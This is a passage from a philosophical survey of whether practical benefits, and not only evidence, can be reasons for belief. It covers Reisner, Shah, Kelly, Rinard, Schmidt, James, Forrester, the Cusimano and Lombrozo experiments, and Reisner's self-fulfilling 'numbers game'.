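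Reisner grants that we cannot will our beliefs, but asks what "can" means in the principle that "ought" implies "can". If it means "can will", the principle implies that there is nothing we ought to believe, since we can't will ourselves to believe even what the evidence supports.

If "can" refers to what is psychologically possible, the principle still rules out too much. Reisner imagines Jim, whom a cult kidnapped and taught that all scientists are liars. After ten years, nothing can change his mind. Jim reads that a zoologist has discovered a new species of mammal and that other zoologists have carefully documented it. He is psychologically incapable of concluding anything except that there is no such species. So by this principle, it would be false that he ought to believe in the species, however good the evidence. In general, the worse someone's thinking became, the fewer evidential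 reasons she would have.

If "can" refers to physical possibility, the principle rules out too little. A future neurologist might rewire Jim's brain so that he believed Japan was next to Ghana and became distracted whenever he tried to work out why. Jim would have neither acquired nor kept this belief because of evidence. Since this is physically possible, the principle does not rule out a practical reason to have such a belief.

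An evidentialist might look for a sense of "can" between these, in which you can believe something if a person whose mind was working properly could come to believe it by considering the reasons for it. This would let Jim's evidence count and might exclude bribes. But the evidentialist would then have to say what it is for a mind to work properly, and defining this as believing on the evidence would assume the conclusion. *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* describes how philosophers have largely given up the argument from "ought implies can" in favour of arguments about the kind of reasoning that leads to belief.

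### Reasoning about what to believe

If you wonder whether to believe that kale is healthier than suet, you will probably start thinking about vitamins and fat, and so about whether kale *is* healthier. Nishi Shah holds that this shift is part of what it is to deliberate about belief. The question whether to believe *p* becomes the question whether *p* is true, and only evidence helps to answer that.

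Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, sets out the argument that Shah built on this idea in 2006:

1. A consideration is a reason to do or believe something only if it can move you towards it in the way that a premise in deliberation does.
2. To move you in that way, it must be able to lead you directly to do or believe the thing in question.
3. Only evidence can lead you directly to a belief.
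4. So only evidence can be a reason for belief.

Pascal's calculation might lead you directly to intend to go to church, and going to church might then lead you to believe in God. But the calculation cannot lead you to that belief without some such step, so in Shah's view it is not a reason to believe.

Someone might deny the third premise. In *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, Reisner describes a dying man who thinks that obliteration is too terrible to contemplate, and concludes that he will be reincarnated. People do reason like this, and the man moves directly from his premise to his belief. Rinard reports that Jonathan Way accepts that people can reason from benefits to beliefs, but thinks that they reason badly. Way therefore proposes that a reason must be able to lead you directly to a belief by *good* reasoning. The dying man's reasoning does look bad, but a pragmatist may ask what makes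 it bad, apart from his lack of evidence.

Pamela Hieronymi holds that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. A reason to believe *p* bears on whether *p*, while a reason to intend to do something bears on whether to do it. The same fact can bear on both sorts of question. In one of Reisner's examples, you are on safari and see a rhino charging at you. This bears on whether the rhino is angry and on whether to dive behind your Land Rover. By contrast, an offer of $1,000,000 for believing that 2+2=5 bears on whether to take a belief-inducing pill, but not on whether 2+2=5. Hieronymi calls such an offer the wrong kind of reason for the belief. Reisner finds it unclear whether she thinks reasons of the wrong kind have the same normative significance as those of the right kind.

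He also objects that "bearing on a question" has two meanings. What bears on whether kale is healthier than suet is evidence about kale and suet. For intention, the phrase must instead mean bearing on the right way to answer the question. Otherwise, what bears on whether to boil the cabbage would be evidence about whether you are going to boil it, and forming an intention would amount to predicting what you will do. But if the phrase means the same for belief, it isn't obvious that evidence alone determines the right way to answer whether *p*. If you ask a friend whether your expensive new painting is tasteful, she might reasonably base her answer on what would offend you.

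The painting is not a good example, because the friend is deciding what to say. She can spare your feelings while privately thinking the painting is hideous. To support his objection, Reisner needs a case in which something other than evidence properly settles what she *thinks* of the painting. The case of the dying man is closer, but most people would not call that reasoning proper. Still, Hieronymi's account doesn't explain why only evidence can properly settle the question whether *p*, which an evidentialist has to explain to convince a pragmatist.

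Kelly, whose argument Rinard also sets out, holds that a reason for a belief must be capable of being its basis. His test is that if you keep a belief after recognising that some consideration no longer holds, then, other things being equal, that consideration was not the basis of your belief. For example, a woman who finds Pascal's Wager convincing might join a community of believers and eventually come to believe in God. If she then rereads Pascal and decides that believing has a lower expected value than not believing, she won't immediately lose her faith. At most she will start trying to get rid of it, perhaps by planning to join a community of atheists. Kelly concludes that the expected benefit was never the basis of her belief.

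Beliefs based on evidence usually behave differently. If you believe your train leaves at six because you read it in a timetable, and then notice the timetable is two years old, you immediately stop being sure. The convert's belief presumably now rests on other things, such as what her new friends have told her.

### Wool socks and the toxin puzzle

Rinard replies that Shah's and Kelly's tests would rule out reasons that nobody doubts. Suppose you are getting ready to go snowshoeing. Your feet were cold last time in cotton socks, so you have a good reason to wear wool. But thinking about your comfort leads directly only to an intention to wear wool socks. You then have to open a drawer, find the socks and put them on. So your comfort fails Shah's test.

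Wearing wool socks for comfort fails Kelly's test too. After an hour of exercise your feet are uncomfortably hot, so you no longer have your reason for wearing wool, but you keep the socks on until you can sit down, take off your snowshoes and change. By Kelly's test, comfort was not your basis for wearing them. Obviously it was, so Rinard concludes that something can be a reason even if it works slowly and through several steps. The convert's expected benefit led her to believe in much the same way.

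An evidentialist might answer that comfort is a reason to *put on* the socks, not to wear them. Rinard says this is still not direct enough, since comfort leads you to intend to put them on, and only the intention leads you to do it. The evidentialist could relax the test to let a reason work through an intention. But a test that required an intention would exclude evidence, because evidence leads to belief without any intention to believe.

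That leaves the possibility that practical reasons are, strictly speaking, reasons for intentions. Rinard argues against this with a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. Someone offers you an enormous sum of money if you intend today to drink a mug of toxin tomorrow. The toxin won't kill you, but it will give you an unpleasant couple of hours. You get the money for having the intention, whether or not you go on to drink. By tomorrow you will either have earned the money or missed your chance, so there will be no point in drinking. You know this in advance, so it is hard to see how you can intend to drink. The money is an excellent reason to *want* the intention, but it seems unable to lead you directly to form it. By Shah's test, then, the money is no reason to intend.

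Rinard concludes that the tests would rule out all practical reasons, including those for action. Both sides accept practical reasons for action, so a pragmatist can reject the tests. She does not think this proves pragmatism, although she holds that all reasons for belief are practical. In her view the two sides are back in a stalemate, and neither has an argument that ought to convince the other.

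Shah accepts Rinard's conclusion about intentions. As she notes, he argued in 2008 that the benefits of having an intention are not reasons to have it. But he cannot easily give up the claim that comfort is a reason to put on socks, so he needs some sense in which comfort can move you directly to put them on, even if an intention comes in between.

Schmidt tries to provide one by distinguishing causes from means. Between your thinking about cold feet and your hand moving towards the drawer, neurons fire and perhaps you form an intention. But you don't move your hand *by* firing your neurons or *by* forming an intention, because neither is a means that you take. You have to take means to end up wearing socks or believing in God. A simple movement can therefore be a direct response to a practical reason, and a belief can be a direct response to evidence, but wearing wool socks is never a direct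 response to a reason.

Schmidt still has to explain why comfort seems to be a reason to wear the socks. He argues that wearing socks is a state, like being outside or having short hair, and not something you actively do. ("I wore my wool socks" would be a joke answer to "What did you do at the weekend?") People do talk about reasons for being in states. On a fine day, for example, a friend might tell you that you should be outside. But this would be absurd if you couldn't leave the building all day, unless your friend only meant that being outside would be good for you. Schmidt takes this to suggest that the good weather is really a reason to go outside or stay there. If so, comfort is a reason to put the socks on and keep them on, and the expected benefit of faith is a reason to do things that produce or preserve faith.

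On this account, practical reasons for belief are like practical reasons for having short hair, in that both are only reasons to act. Rinard is therefore right to compare belief to wearing socks, but to use the comparison against evidentialism, a pragmatist has to show that a reason to be in a state is more than a reason to get into it or stay in it.

### Reasons to want the belief

Other evidentialists treat rewards similarly. John Skorupski holds that a reward for believing something is a reason to cause yourself to believe it, and Derek Parfit holds that it is a reason to want to believe it. Both can therefore agree with most people that you should do what you can to satisfy the demon.

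The same approach can explain some ordinary remarks about what people ought to believe. Someone who says that people ought not to have racist beliefs may mean that the evidence is against those beliefs. But often the speaker is also making a moral criticism. Schmidt suggests that evidentialists can take this criticism to be about actions, such as failing to inquire, reflect or direct one's attention properly.

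Reisner thinks that this approach is wrong about what the reward is a reason to do. In his example, a wealthy eccentric offers Joe half his fortune if Joe believes next Tuesday that it is Wednesday. Joe might miss a few appointments, but he would be rich. According to the evidentialist, Joe has a reason to cause himself to believe that it is Wednesday, but no reason to believe it.

Reisner compares Joe with Jill, who has tickets for a concert that does not admit latecomers. She has a reason to arrive on time, and because of that she has a reason to leave home early. If a friend forced her into a car and took her to the door of the hall, she would still get in, because how she got there does not matter. Likewise, Geoff is paying for the belief and does not care how Joe comes to have it. So Joe seems to have a reason to have the belief, and because of that a reason to bring it about.

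But an evidentialist can explain Joe's reason differently. Having the belief would be good for Joe, and if something would be good for you, that often gives you a reason to bring it about. Having a more generous employer would also be good for Joe, and this might give him a reason to look for one, but we don't need to add that he has a reason for his employer to be generous.

Reisner also points out that Joe is in an uncomfortable position if he ought to cause himself to believe that it is Wednesday but, given the evidence, ought to believe that it isn't, because he can't do both. This is a problem only for evidentialists who think that practical and evidential reasons are comparable, and an evidentialist can deny that they are.

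In *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, Reisner gives a case that is harder to redescribe. A demon will bring about some terrible outcome, such as the end of the world, unless you believe a certain falsehood. All your evidence is against it, but you already believe it. The demon will also destroy the world if you do anything that counts as causing yourself to believe it. You have no desire to believe it, but you go on believing it, and the world survives.

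According to the evidentialist, you have no reason for your belief and excellent reasons against it. You have not responded to a reason to cause the belief, because causing it would have been a disaster. If there is a reason to want the belief, you have not responded to that either. So on this view you are in no respect as you ought to be, although you have saved the world and done no harm. Reisner thinks this verdict would appeal only to someone who already accepts an evidentialist theory.

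One response is that you still have a reason to leave your belief alone, for instance by avoiding anyone who might correct it, but the demon could forbid that as well. A more general response is that something can be good without there being a reason for it. It is good that you have the belief, but it is also good when a change in the wind saves a village from a forest fire, and the wind had no reason to change.

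Schmidt uses what he calls the motivational constraint to distinguish what is good from what you have a reason for. A consideration is a reason for you to respond in some way only if you can respond in that way *for* that reason. He imagines that you will get a huge reward for being at the top of a mountain, but will lose it if you take any means of getting there. If you are at the bottom, it would be good for you to be at the top, and a strong gust of wind might carry you up. But you would not be there for a reason, because to be in a state for a reason you must have brought it about, or be maintaining it, for that reason. So you have no reason to be at the top. If the constraint is correct, an evidentialist can likewise say that in the demon case it would be good for you to have the belief, but you have no reason to have it.

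A weaker version of the constraint requires only that the consideration can move you to respond in some way, such as by wanting or hoping to be at the top. You could then have a reason to be at the top. But Schmidt thinks a pragmatist would have to explain what that reason adds to your reasons for wanting and hoping to be there.

Schmidt assumes the motivational constraint without defending it, and some philosophers reject it. Suppose your friends have organised a surprise party for you. The party seems to be a reason for you to go, but you can't go for that reason, because knowing about the party would ruin the surprise. Way and Daniel Whiting reply that the constraint requires only a general capacity to respond to the reason, and people are generally capable of going somewhere because there is a party.

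Another way to loosen the constraint is to require only that you could respond for the reason in some closely similar situation. You would then have a reason to be at the top of the mountain, since you could easily have received an offer that allowed climbing. But, as Schmidt notes, you would also have a reason to climb. That is hard to accept when climbing would lose you the reward, and harder still in the demon's case, where you would have a reason to do something that would destroy the world.

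## The case that benefits can justify belief

A pragmatist can reject Schmidt's motivational constraint, so cases about demons are unlikely to settle the dispute. William James started from a more common situation, in which a person has to take some position on an important question that the evidence doesn't answer. *The Will to Believe* (1896) defends the right to religious belief in that situation, a much narrower claim than its title suggests.

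### James's conditions

James calls anything that someone might propose for your belief a hypothesis, and a choice between two hypotheses an option. An option is "genuine" if it is:

- live, meaning that both hypotheses strike you as real possibilities. James thought the choice between agnosticism and Christianity was live for his audience, and that the choice between theosophy and Islam probably wasn't.
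- forced, meaning that you can't avoid choosing. You can avoid choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one, because you can stay at home. You can't avoid choosing between accepting a truth and going without it.
- momentous, meaning that the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and you can't easily reverse your decision. An invitation to join a North Pole expedition would be momentous. A chemist who spends a year on a hypothesis that comes to nothing has lost only his time.

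James says our "passional nature" may, and in fact must, decide a genuine option when intellectual grounds cannot. In his view, leaving the question open is also a passional decision and carries the same risk of missing the truth.

James's principle is far narrower than a rule to believe whatever benefits us. Believing that 2+2=5 is not a live possibility for anyone, and arithmetic settles the question. Clifford's shipowner could have had his ship inspected, so the principle gives him no excuse. James thinks we hardly ever have to take a side on scientific questions. It makes no difference to most people whether they have a theory of X-rays, so they should wait for the evidence. He also thinks Pascal's argument for masses and holy water cannot persuade people for whom that option is dead, however large the prize.

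James argues that religion meets the conditions for anyone to whom it is a live option. He takes religion to claim that the best things are eternal, and that we are better off even now if we believe this. If religion is true, someone who waits for proof misses this present benefit just as surely as someone who disbelieves. James compares him to a man who puts off proposing to a woman until he is sure she will prove an angel, and so loses her as certainly as if he had married someone else.

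Every proposition presents a forced option in the sense that you either believe it or you don't. The religious option is forced in a more interesting sense only if doubters lose the same benefit as disbelievers. But a woman who is 40% confident that God exists might still pray, go to church and live as a Christian, and it isn't obvious that she would miss the benefit. James measures belief by willingness to act, so he might count her as a believer. If so, he is defending something close to what Soter calls acceptance, which an evidentialist can allow.

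### The risk in suspending judgement

Clifford's rule reduces the risk of error, because you can't be wrong about a question if you have no opinion on it. James replies that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that pursuing one can get in the way of the other. Someone who never believed anything would also know nothing. James likens Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to keep out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. He thinks Clifford's preference for avoiding error is itself a passion, the fear of being duped, and he sees no proof that being duped through hope is so much worse than being duped through fear.

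This is a good reply to the idea that suspending judgement has no downside. It doesn't show that comfort or happiness can be a reason to believe, though, because both of James's aims concern the truth. An evidentialist could agree that Clifford demands too much evidence and still say that only evidence can justify belief. To show that benefits can justify it too, James has to rely on the present benefit of faith.

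James also argues that a rule of thinking is irrational if it would absolutely prevent him from acknowledging certain truths even if they existed. But sensible rules can do this. A rule against trusting horoscopes would keep you from any truth you could learn only from horoscopes, which is a poor reason to start trusting them.

### One standard for everything

Some readers take James to mean that a benefit is a reason for belief only when the evidence doesn't strongly favor either side. Rinard finds this restriction ad hoc. Suppose your life would probably go better if you believed you could jump over a stream. Strong evidence that you can't might make the belief a bad idea overall, but she doesn't see why it should stop the benefit from counting in the belief's favor. James could answer that the restriction follows from his argument, since he argued only that something has to settle a question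 the evidence leaves open, not that benefits always count.

Rinard's own view has no such restriction. She argued for it in 2017, and Singh sets out the argument in *Evidentialism Doesn't Make an Exception for Belief*. Practical considerations determine whether it is rational to wear a raincoat, mow the lawn or belong to a professional association, but evidentialists use a different standard for belief. Rinard thinks that a theory with one standard for every state is simpler, and so better. She also objects to keeping both standards and saying that a belief can be practically rational but epistemically irrational. Rationality is supposed to guide us, she argues, and two conflicting verdicts on the same belief, with no way of comparing them, would not do so.

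Rinard thinks there is nearly always a practical reason to believe what the evidence supports, so her view doesn't recommend believing whatever is pleasant. Suppose a reliable friend who is collecting you from the airport says he'll be driving a white Toyota Camry. His word is a reason to believe him because you need to find the car. If an ornithologist tells you that there are black swans in Australia, and you will never go there, the information has no obvious use. But you probably have some curiosity about birds, and according to Rinard that is enough to give you a practical reason to believe the ornithologist. Evidence would give you no reason to believe something only if the truth about it made no difference to anyone's life and you didn't care about it at all. Rinard suspects that there are few actual cases like this, if any.

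Miriam McCormick also thinks that the norms of belief are ultimately practical, but she derives them from the role belief plays in a whole life. In *Believing Against the Evidence* (2015), she argues that we value following the evidence because it generally helps us achieve our aims and live well together, and that a belief the evidence doesn't support can sometimes be permissible because it serves the same purpose. This makes it natural to ask how a habit of believing in a certain way would affect someone's life, as well as what they would gain from a single belief.

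Rinard, Barry Maguire and Jack Woods hold that all reasons for belief are practical. Reisner, Leary and Christopher Howard hold a mixed view, on which only some are. The two views differ about the person who has no use for or interest in the truth about black swans. Rinard would say that the ornithologist's testimony gives him no reason to believe anything, while on the mixed view it still gives him an evidential reason. Most people would probably side with the mixed view here, but its defenders must then explain how practical and evidential reasons combine.

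### Raincoats and regrets

Singh denies that evidentialists treat belief as an exception. He traces the rationality of the states on Rinard's list to actions, such as putting on a raincoat or choosing not to take it off, much as Schmidt does with wool socks. He thinks we should compare belief with other mental states directed at something, such as fear, hope, regret and desire, which we don't usually judge by their benefits. Regret can be rational when you have done something regrettable, even if it does you no good. Singh also cites Derek Parfit's case in which you need to sleep but wanting to sleep keeps you awake, where sleep is still desirable even though the desire for it is a nuisance.

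From such cases he builds the following argument:

1. Whether a mental state of this kind is rational depends only on considerations that bear on whether it is correct.
2. A belief is correct if and only if it is true.
3. So whether a belief is rational depends only on considerations that bear on its truth.
4. The considerations that bear on whether a belief is true are exactly the evidential ones.
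5. So whether a belief is rational depends only on evidence.

Fear is correct when its object is dangerous, so evidence of danger plays the same role for fear as evidence of truth does for belief. Evidentialists therefore have a single account of belief, fear and similar mental states.

Singh doesn't expect his argument to convert pragmatists, who can reject the first premise. A surgeon's fear that an operation will go wrong may be correct and still make her hands shake. A pragmatist can grant that it is correct and ask why she ought to have it. But Singh only needs to show that evidentialism can be as unified as pragmatism, and he seems to succeed. If so, Rinard's appeal to simplicity gives an undecided reader little reason to prefer pragmatism.

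### Promises and friends

Some philosophers think that ordinary moral life requires beliefs that go beyond the evidence. As Rinard reports, Berislav Marušić argues that you can't sincerely promise to do something unless you believe you will do it. Suppose two statisticians marry and vow to stay together for life, though they know that most marriages like theirs end in divorce. If Marušić is right, they can't make this vow sincerely unless they believe they will keep it. They have good reason to make the vow, so they seem to have good reason to believe they will keep it.

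Evidentialists might cite the couple's devotion as further evidence that the marriage will last, though the couples who later divorced presumably felt devoted too. A better response is that a sincere promise requires a firm intention, not a belief that you will succeed. A smoker can sincerely promise to give up while knowing that he may well fail. The value of the marriage is then a reason to intend to stay, which evidentialists can accept. But "I promise to stay with you, though I probably won't" is hardly a vow, so they may have to say that the statisticians should promise only to do their best.

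Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller argue that friendship can also give us reasons for belief that are not evidence. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, give an example. Campus police find cocaine in the room of a student, John. John tells Adam, a close friend since childhood, that it isn't his, and asks Adam to believe him. Adam then learns that John has no roommate, has been seen with drug dealers and has been missing classes. On Stroud's account, a good friend would look harder than a stranger for flaws in the case against John and for innocent explanations of what he did.

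An evidentialist can accept much of this. Adam has known John for years, so he has evidence about John's character that a stranger lacks. Looking for innocent explanations is an action, and friendship is an ordinary reason to do it. Adam can also stand by John in public, much as the lawyer accepts her client's innocence for the trial. The disagreement is about what Adam should believe if, after doing all this, he still thinks John is probably guilty. Stroud and Keller can point out that John asked for belief, not just support. But John might be less pleased with Adam's belief if he learned that Adam would have held it whatever John had done.

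Other philosophers make similar claims about people who are not friends. Ryan Preston-Roedder holds that faith in human goodness, which may go beyond the evidence, is a moral virtue that Gandhi and Martin Luther King shared. Tamar Gendler argues that opposing racism can require believing against the evidence, for example when race correlates with something else. An evidentialist can reply that a correlation across a group is often weak evidence about an individual, and that there are moral reasons not to act on it. This reply is less convincing when the evidence about the individual is strong.

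### Choosing a useful falsehood

Suppose you decide to believe whatever will do you the most good, and you would like to believe that your business partner is honest. Whether that belief will benefit you depends largely on whether he is stealing from you. To find out, you have to look at the accounts, and if they show that he is, you can no longer innocently believe he is honest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, makes the general objection in his 2007 essay "Doublethink". To choose a useful falsehood wisely, you would first need an accurate view of the world, and you would then have to forget both that view and the fact that you had forgotten it. If you skip the first step, you are choosing to be biased without knowing how much harm it will do you.

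In some cases you do know whether a belief would benefit you. The demon tells you exactly what will happen if you don't believe that 2+2=5. You might also know that a certain kind of optimism usually helps people in your position, without knowing whether the optimistic belief is true in your own case. The objection also has less force against James, who permits such belief only where the intellect cannot discover the truth. It does show that "believe what benefits you" would be a hard policy to follow from day to day. But benefits could still be reasons for belief, since people often have reasons they are badly placed to act on.

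A related objection is that false beliefs lead to other false beliefs. People use their beliefs as premises, so a statistician who convinces herself that her marriage is safe may conclude that its problems are trivial, or that the divorce figures are badly flawed. The second conclusion could make her worse at her job. Rinard can count all these harms against the original belief, since they are practical, but nobody can list them in advance. Soter's juror can try to keep what she knows about the defendant out of her reasoning, whereas someone who has deceived herself doesn't know which belief to exclude. So a pragmatist has good reason to be cautious about adopting beliefs for small benefits, although that reason would not outweigh something as large as the demon's threat.

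### Does the debate assume evidentialism?

In almost everything they have written on this subject, philosophers argue that pragmatism is true or false. Forrester, in *Practical Reasons for Pragmatism*, objects that this approach favours evidentialism, because arguments are evidence and, on the evidentialist view, you should decide by evidence. If all reasons for belief are practical, as one form of pragmatism holds, you should instead ask what you would gain by being a pragmatist.

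Forrester thinks you would gain a lot. Consider the occasions in your life on which evidence and benefit favour different beliefs. On each occasion *i*, let *bᵢ* be the utility of the more beneficial belief and *eᵢ* the utility of the one that the evidence supports. Your practical reason to be a pragmatist is then the sum

P = Σ (*bᵢ* − *eᵢ*)

Every term in P is positive because the pragmatist forms the more beneficial belief each time. If there were three such occasions, with differences of 2, 5 and 40, P would be 47. To make it better for you to be an evidentialist, an eccentric billionaire would have to offer a bribe worth more than 47.

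Forrester adds that each theory could imply that you should not believe it. If the evidence supports pragmatism, evidentialism implies that you should give up evidentialism, and you also have evidence that it is false. Pragmatism implies the same about itself if a billionaire's bribe makes evidentialism the more beneficial belief, but the bribe is no evidence that pragmatism is false. Forrester concludes that this self-defeat is both worse and more likely for evidentialism.

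The calculation assumes that a pragmatist will form the more beneficial belief each time. Yudkowsky's objection gives some reason to doubt this, and a pragmatist who often misjudged the benefits could end up with less than an evidentialist. An evidentialist will also say that P, even if it is large, measures how useful it is to believe in pragmatism, which has no bearing on whether pragmatism is true. Arturs Logins makes a related point about a philosopher who is bribed to accept pragmatism. Pragmatism implies that he ought to accept it, but a philosopher should not accept a theory without a good argument, and a bribe isn't one. Forrester replies that the question is what a person ought to believe overall, not what he ought to believe as a philosopher.

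Defending a view with evidence probably doesn't require assuming evidentialism, either. People who read about this debate mostly want to know which view is true. According to Rinard, this curiosity gives them a practical reason to follow the evidence, so a pragmatist can argue from evidence without inconsistency.

### What people think others ought to believe

Cusimano and Lombrozo tested whether people without philosophical training accept moral grounds for belief. In their first experiment, 839 adults in the United States each read one of six stories in which the evidence favoured one belief and a moral consideration favoured another. Participants estimated what an impartial AI would conclude from everything the main character knew. They then said what the character ought to believe and what range of estimates the evidence allowed. The table shows the average probability that participants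 assigned to the morally preferable belief and the share who recommended an estimate more optimistic than they thought the evidence allowed.

| Morally preferable belief | Best estimate on the evidence | What the character ought to believe | Recommended going beyond the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| My marriage will last | 49% | 68% | 33% |
| My husband will survive his cancer | 24% | 36% | 23% |
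| The Black man approaching me is not dangerous | 30% | 39% | 14% |
| My badly behaved pupil will behave tomorrow | 17% | 25% | 13% |
| My friend is innocent | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| The woman approaching me is a surgeon, not a nurse | 30% | 31% | 8% |

The difference between the first two columns of figures was statistically significant in every story except the last. Overall, 53% of participants said the character ought to be more optimistic than the best estimate. Most of them stayed within the range they thought the evidence allowed, and only 17% of the whole sample went beyond it. The largest differences were in the marriage and cancer stories, where optimism might improve the outcome. That possibility cannot explain the result for John, since Adam's opinion has no effect on whose cocaine it was, but the difference there was only five percentage points.

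A second experiment, with 1,021 participants, compared two people who had the same information. In one version of John's story, Adam believes John is innocent out of loyalty. Jasmine, who has drifted away from both of them, believes it because she dislikes the thought of anyone getting involved in drugs. Across four such stories, participants rated how justified and permissible each belief was, on a scale from 1 to 7. The optimistic belief scored 5.02 on average when the believer had a moral reason for it, and 4.34 when the believer merely preferred it. Beliefs that followed the evidence scored higher on average than optimistic ones, 5.17 against 4.68.

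Some participants may have suspected that the closer person knew something extra. The third experiment therefore used only the marriage story, and its analysis included only the 142 of 233 participants who thought that a newlywed husband and his friend had nearly the same evidence. These participants put the chance of divorce at a little under 60%. Yet those who read that the husband believed there was no chance of divorce rated his belief at 5.24, while those who read that he believed the chance was 70% rated it at 4.05.

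These answers fit pragmatism, but participants could give them without accepting it. "He ought to believe his marriage will last" could mean that he has a reason to believe it, or only that it would be good if he did. Parfit and Skorupski could accept the claim in the second sense. The results also concern judgements about other people, and PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial* quotes the researchers' caution that participants might hold themselves to a different standard.

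Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, asked 122 people about their own beliefs on topics such as God, free will and the safety of genetically modified food, and then asked 225 more about a different set of topics. The moral value that participants saw in a belief helped to predict whether they held it and how justified they felt, even after allowing for how much evidence they thought they had. This could be partly because people who already hold a belief come to see it as morally valuable. But in later experiments that prompted participants to reason in a morally biased way, they recognised the bias and still approved of their reasoning. An evidentialist can say they were wrong to approve, but can less easily maintain that people never knowingly let anything other than evidence affect what they believe.

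## Beliefs that help to make themselves true

James thought that our passions may settle some questions the evidence leaves open. He also described cases in which believing something changes whether it is true. In one, a climber in the Alps can escape only by making a terrible leap. He has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. Confidence will steady his feet and he will get across. If he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted and trembling, then jump in despair and fall. Whichever he believes will come true, but he will survive only if he believes he can do it, so James thinks he should believe it. James did not extend this to the movements of the stars or the facts of history, which stay the same whatever anyone believes.

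In an example of Rinard's, a patient with a potentially fatal illness has about a 20% chance of recovering if she believes she will survive, and about a 5% chance if she doesn't. The belief quadruples her chance of survival but is still probably false. James, by contrast, writes as if confidence guaranteed a safe landing.

Suppose she isn't sure whether she can get herself to believe it, and let *b* be the probability that she will. Her chance of survival is then

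0.20*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*) = 0.05 + 0.15*b*

If *b* is one half, her chance of surviving is 12.5%. Even if she is certain to acquire the belief, her chance is only 20%, so her evidence never supports the conclusion that she will survive. But if the climber knows how confidence affects him, then once he is confident, he has excellent evidence that he will get across.

Tal and Silva, in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, distinguish beliefs that guarantee their own truth from beliefs that only make it more likely. In an example of a guarantee that they take from Gregory Antill, a billionaire credibly offers you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. An evidentialist will care less about whether the belief guarantees its truth than about how probable it makes it. If confidence raised a climber's chance of success from 30% to 90%, he might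 still fall, but once he was confident he would have good evidence that he wouldn't.

### The numbers game

Reisner uses a game to argue that you can have a reason for a belief when no evidence favours it. In the version in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, a scanner reads your beliefs and a computer then displays a number on a screen. You designed the apparatus yourself, so you know the rules:

- If you believe that a particular positive number *n* will appear, the screen will show *n*/2 + 1.
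- If you believe that a particular number *n* will appear, and *n* is zero or negative, the screen will show *n*/2 − 1.
- If you have no belief about which particular number will appear, the screen will show 16.

The display comes one minute after the scan. If you change your mind during that minute, the computer scans you again and restarts the clock.

If you believe that the number will be 28, it will be 15. If you believe that it will be 15, it will be 8.5. To find a belief that comes true, set the number you believe in equal to the number on the screen:

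*n* = *n*/2 + 1, so *n* = 2

*n* = *n*/2 − 1, so *n* = −2

These two beliefs are stable, because either will be true if you hold it for the full minute. A belief in any other particular number will be false. Having no belief doesn't help, because you know that 16 will then appear. But if you conclude that the number will be 16, it will be 9, and if you conclude 9, it will be 5.5. Each revision halves your distance from 2, but you never reach it, and if you keep revising within the minute, no number appears.

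Before you form a belief, you know that the screen will show 2 if you believe in 2, and −2 if you believe in −2. Reisner stipulates that you have no tendency towards either belief and don't think you have one, so you have no evidence that either number will appear. He then argues:

1. You may believe in 2, and you may believe in −2, because you know that either belief would be true if you held it.
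2. You may not believe in any other particular number, because you know that you would be wrong.
3. You may not suspend judgement, because you know that this would make 16 appear.
4. So you ought to believe in 2 or in −2.
5. If you ought to, you have a reason to, and the reason is not evidence.

*A Short Refutation of Strict Normative Evidentialism* concludes that you can know what truth requires you to believe and still lack evidence for it. This is not yet an argument for pragmatism, since the reason for such a belief is that it would be true, not that it would benefit you.

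### A prize for believing in −2

Suppose someone offers you a prize for believing that the number will be −2. Reisner calls the prize a truth-convergent reason, meaning that it is consistent with your truth-related reasons. You can win it without believing anything false, whereas the demon's victim can save his family only by believing a false sum.

Reisner then makes the case harder by supposing that you already believe the number will be 2 when you hear about the prize, while the screen is still blank. Your evidence now favours 2, because you know what you believe and how the machine works. But if you switched to −2, that belief would be true instead. An evidentialist can object that you would be going against your evidence at the moment of switching, though this objection seems weak when you know that the new belief will be true.

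So the prize can break the tie without leading you to believe something false. It is less clear that the prize can be your reason for believing in −2. Selim Berker discusses a related difficulty in the course handout *Do Self-Fulfilling Beliefs Refute Evidentialism?* (2017). Before you believe in −2, you can only say that it would be true if you believed it. Afterwards you have evidence for it, namely that you believe it and that believing it makes it true. Berker thinks this evidence is plausibly your only basis for the belief once you have it.

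Kelly's test gives a similar result for the prize. If the sponsor withdrew it after 30 seconds, you would keep believing in −2, because you would still know what was about to appear. By that test, the prize was never your basis for the belief, even if it led you to form it. A pragmatist who rejected the test because of the wool socks example can reject it here too.

### Whether the link is evidence

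An evidentialist may say that these cases do contain evidence, namely the known link between the belief and the outcome. Rinard says that in the patient's case, the link is not by itself evidence that she will survive. This is right if the patient is certain that she won't acquire the belief. If she has an even chance of acquiring it, learning about the link raises her probability of survival from 5% to 12.5%, so the link is evidence by Harman's definition, but far too weak to justify believing that she will survive.

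The reply works better when the belief guarantees its own truth. In an earlier version of the numbers game, only one belief was stable. If you understood that game, you might predict that you would settle on that belief, and so have evidence for it in advance. Reisner adds a second stable belief to block this prediction. Berker points out other stable beliefs, such as the belief that *some* even number will appear. If you believe only that, the screen will show 16, and you will be right. But you could also work out that 16 was coming, and as soon as you concluded this, the number would change to 9.

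A stubborn evidentialist could tell you to keep following the evidence anyway, changing your belief from 16 to 9 to 5.5 and so on for as long as you can. Berker thinks this might not be so bad, and he describes a variant in which there seems to be no alternative. If you believe that the number on the screen is *n*, the screen shows *n* + 1, and if you have no such belief, it shows 16. No belief in a particular number is stable, and neither is suspending judgement, so Reisner's reasoning seems to forbid every attitude you could take. Berker is inclined to say that you should start by suspending judgement, even though this will make 16 appear. If an unstable attitude is acceptable in the variant, Reisner needs to explain why it is unacceptable in the original game.

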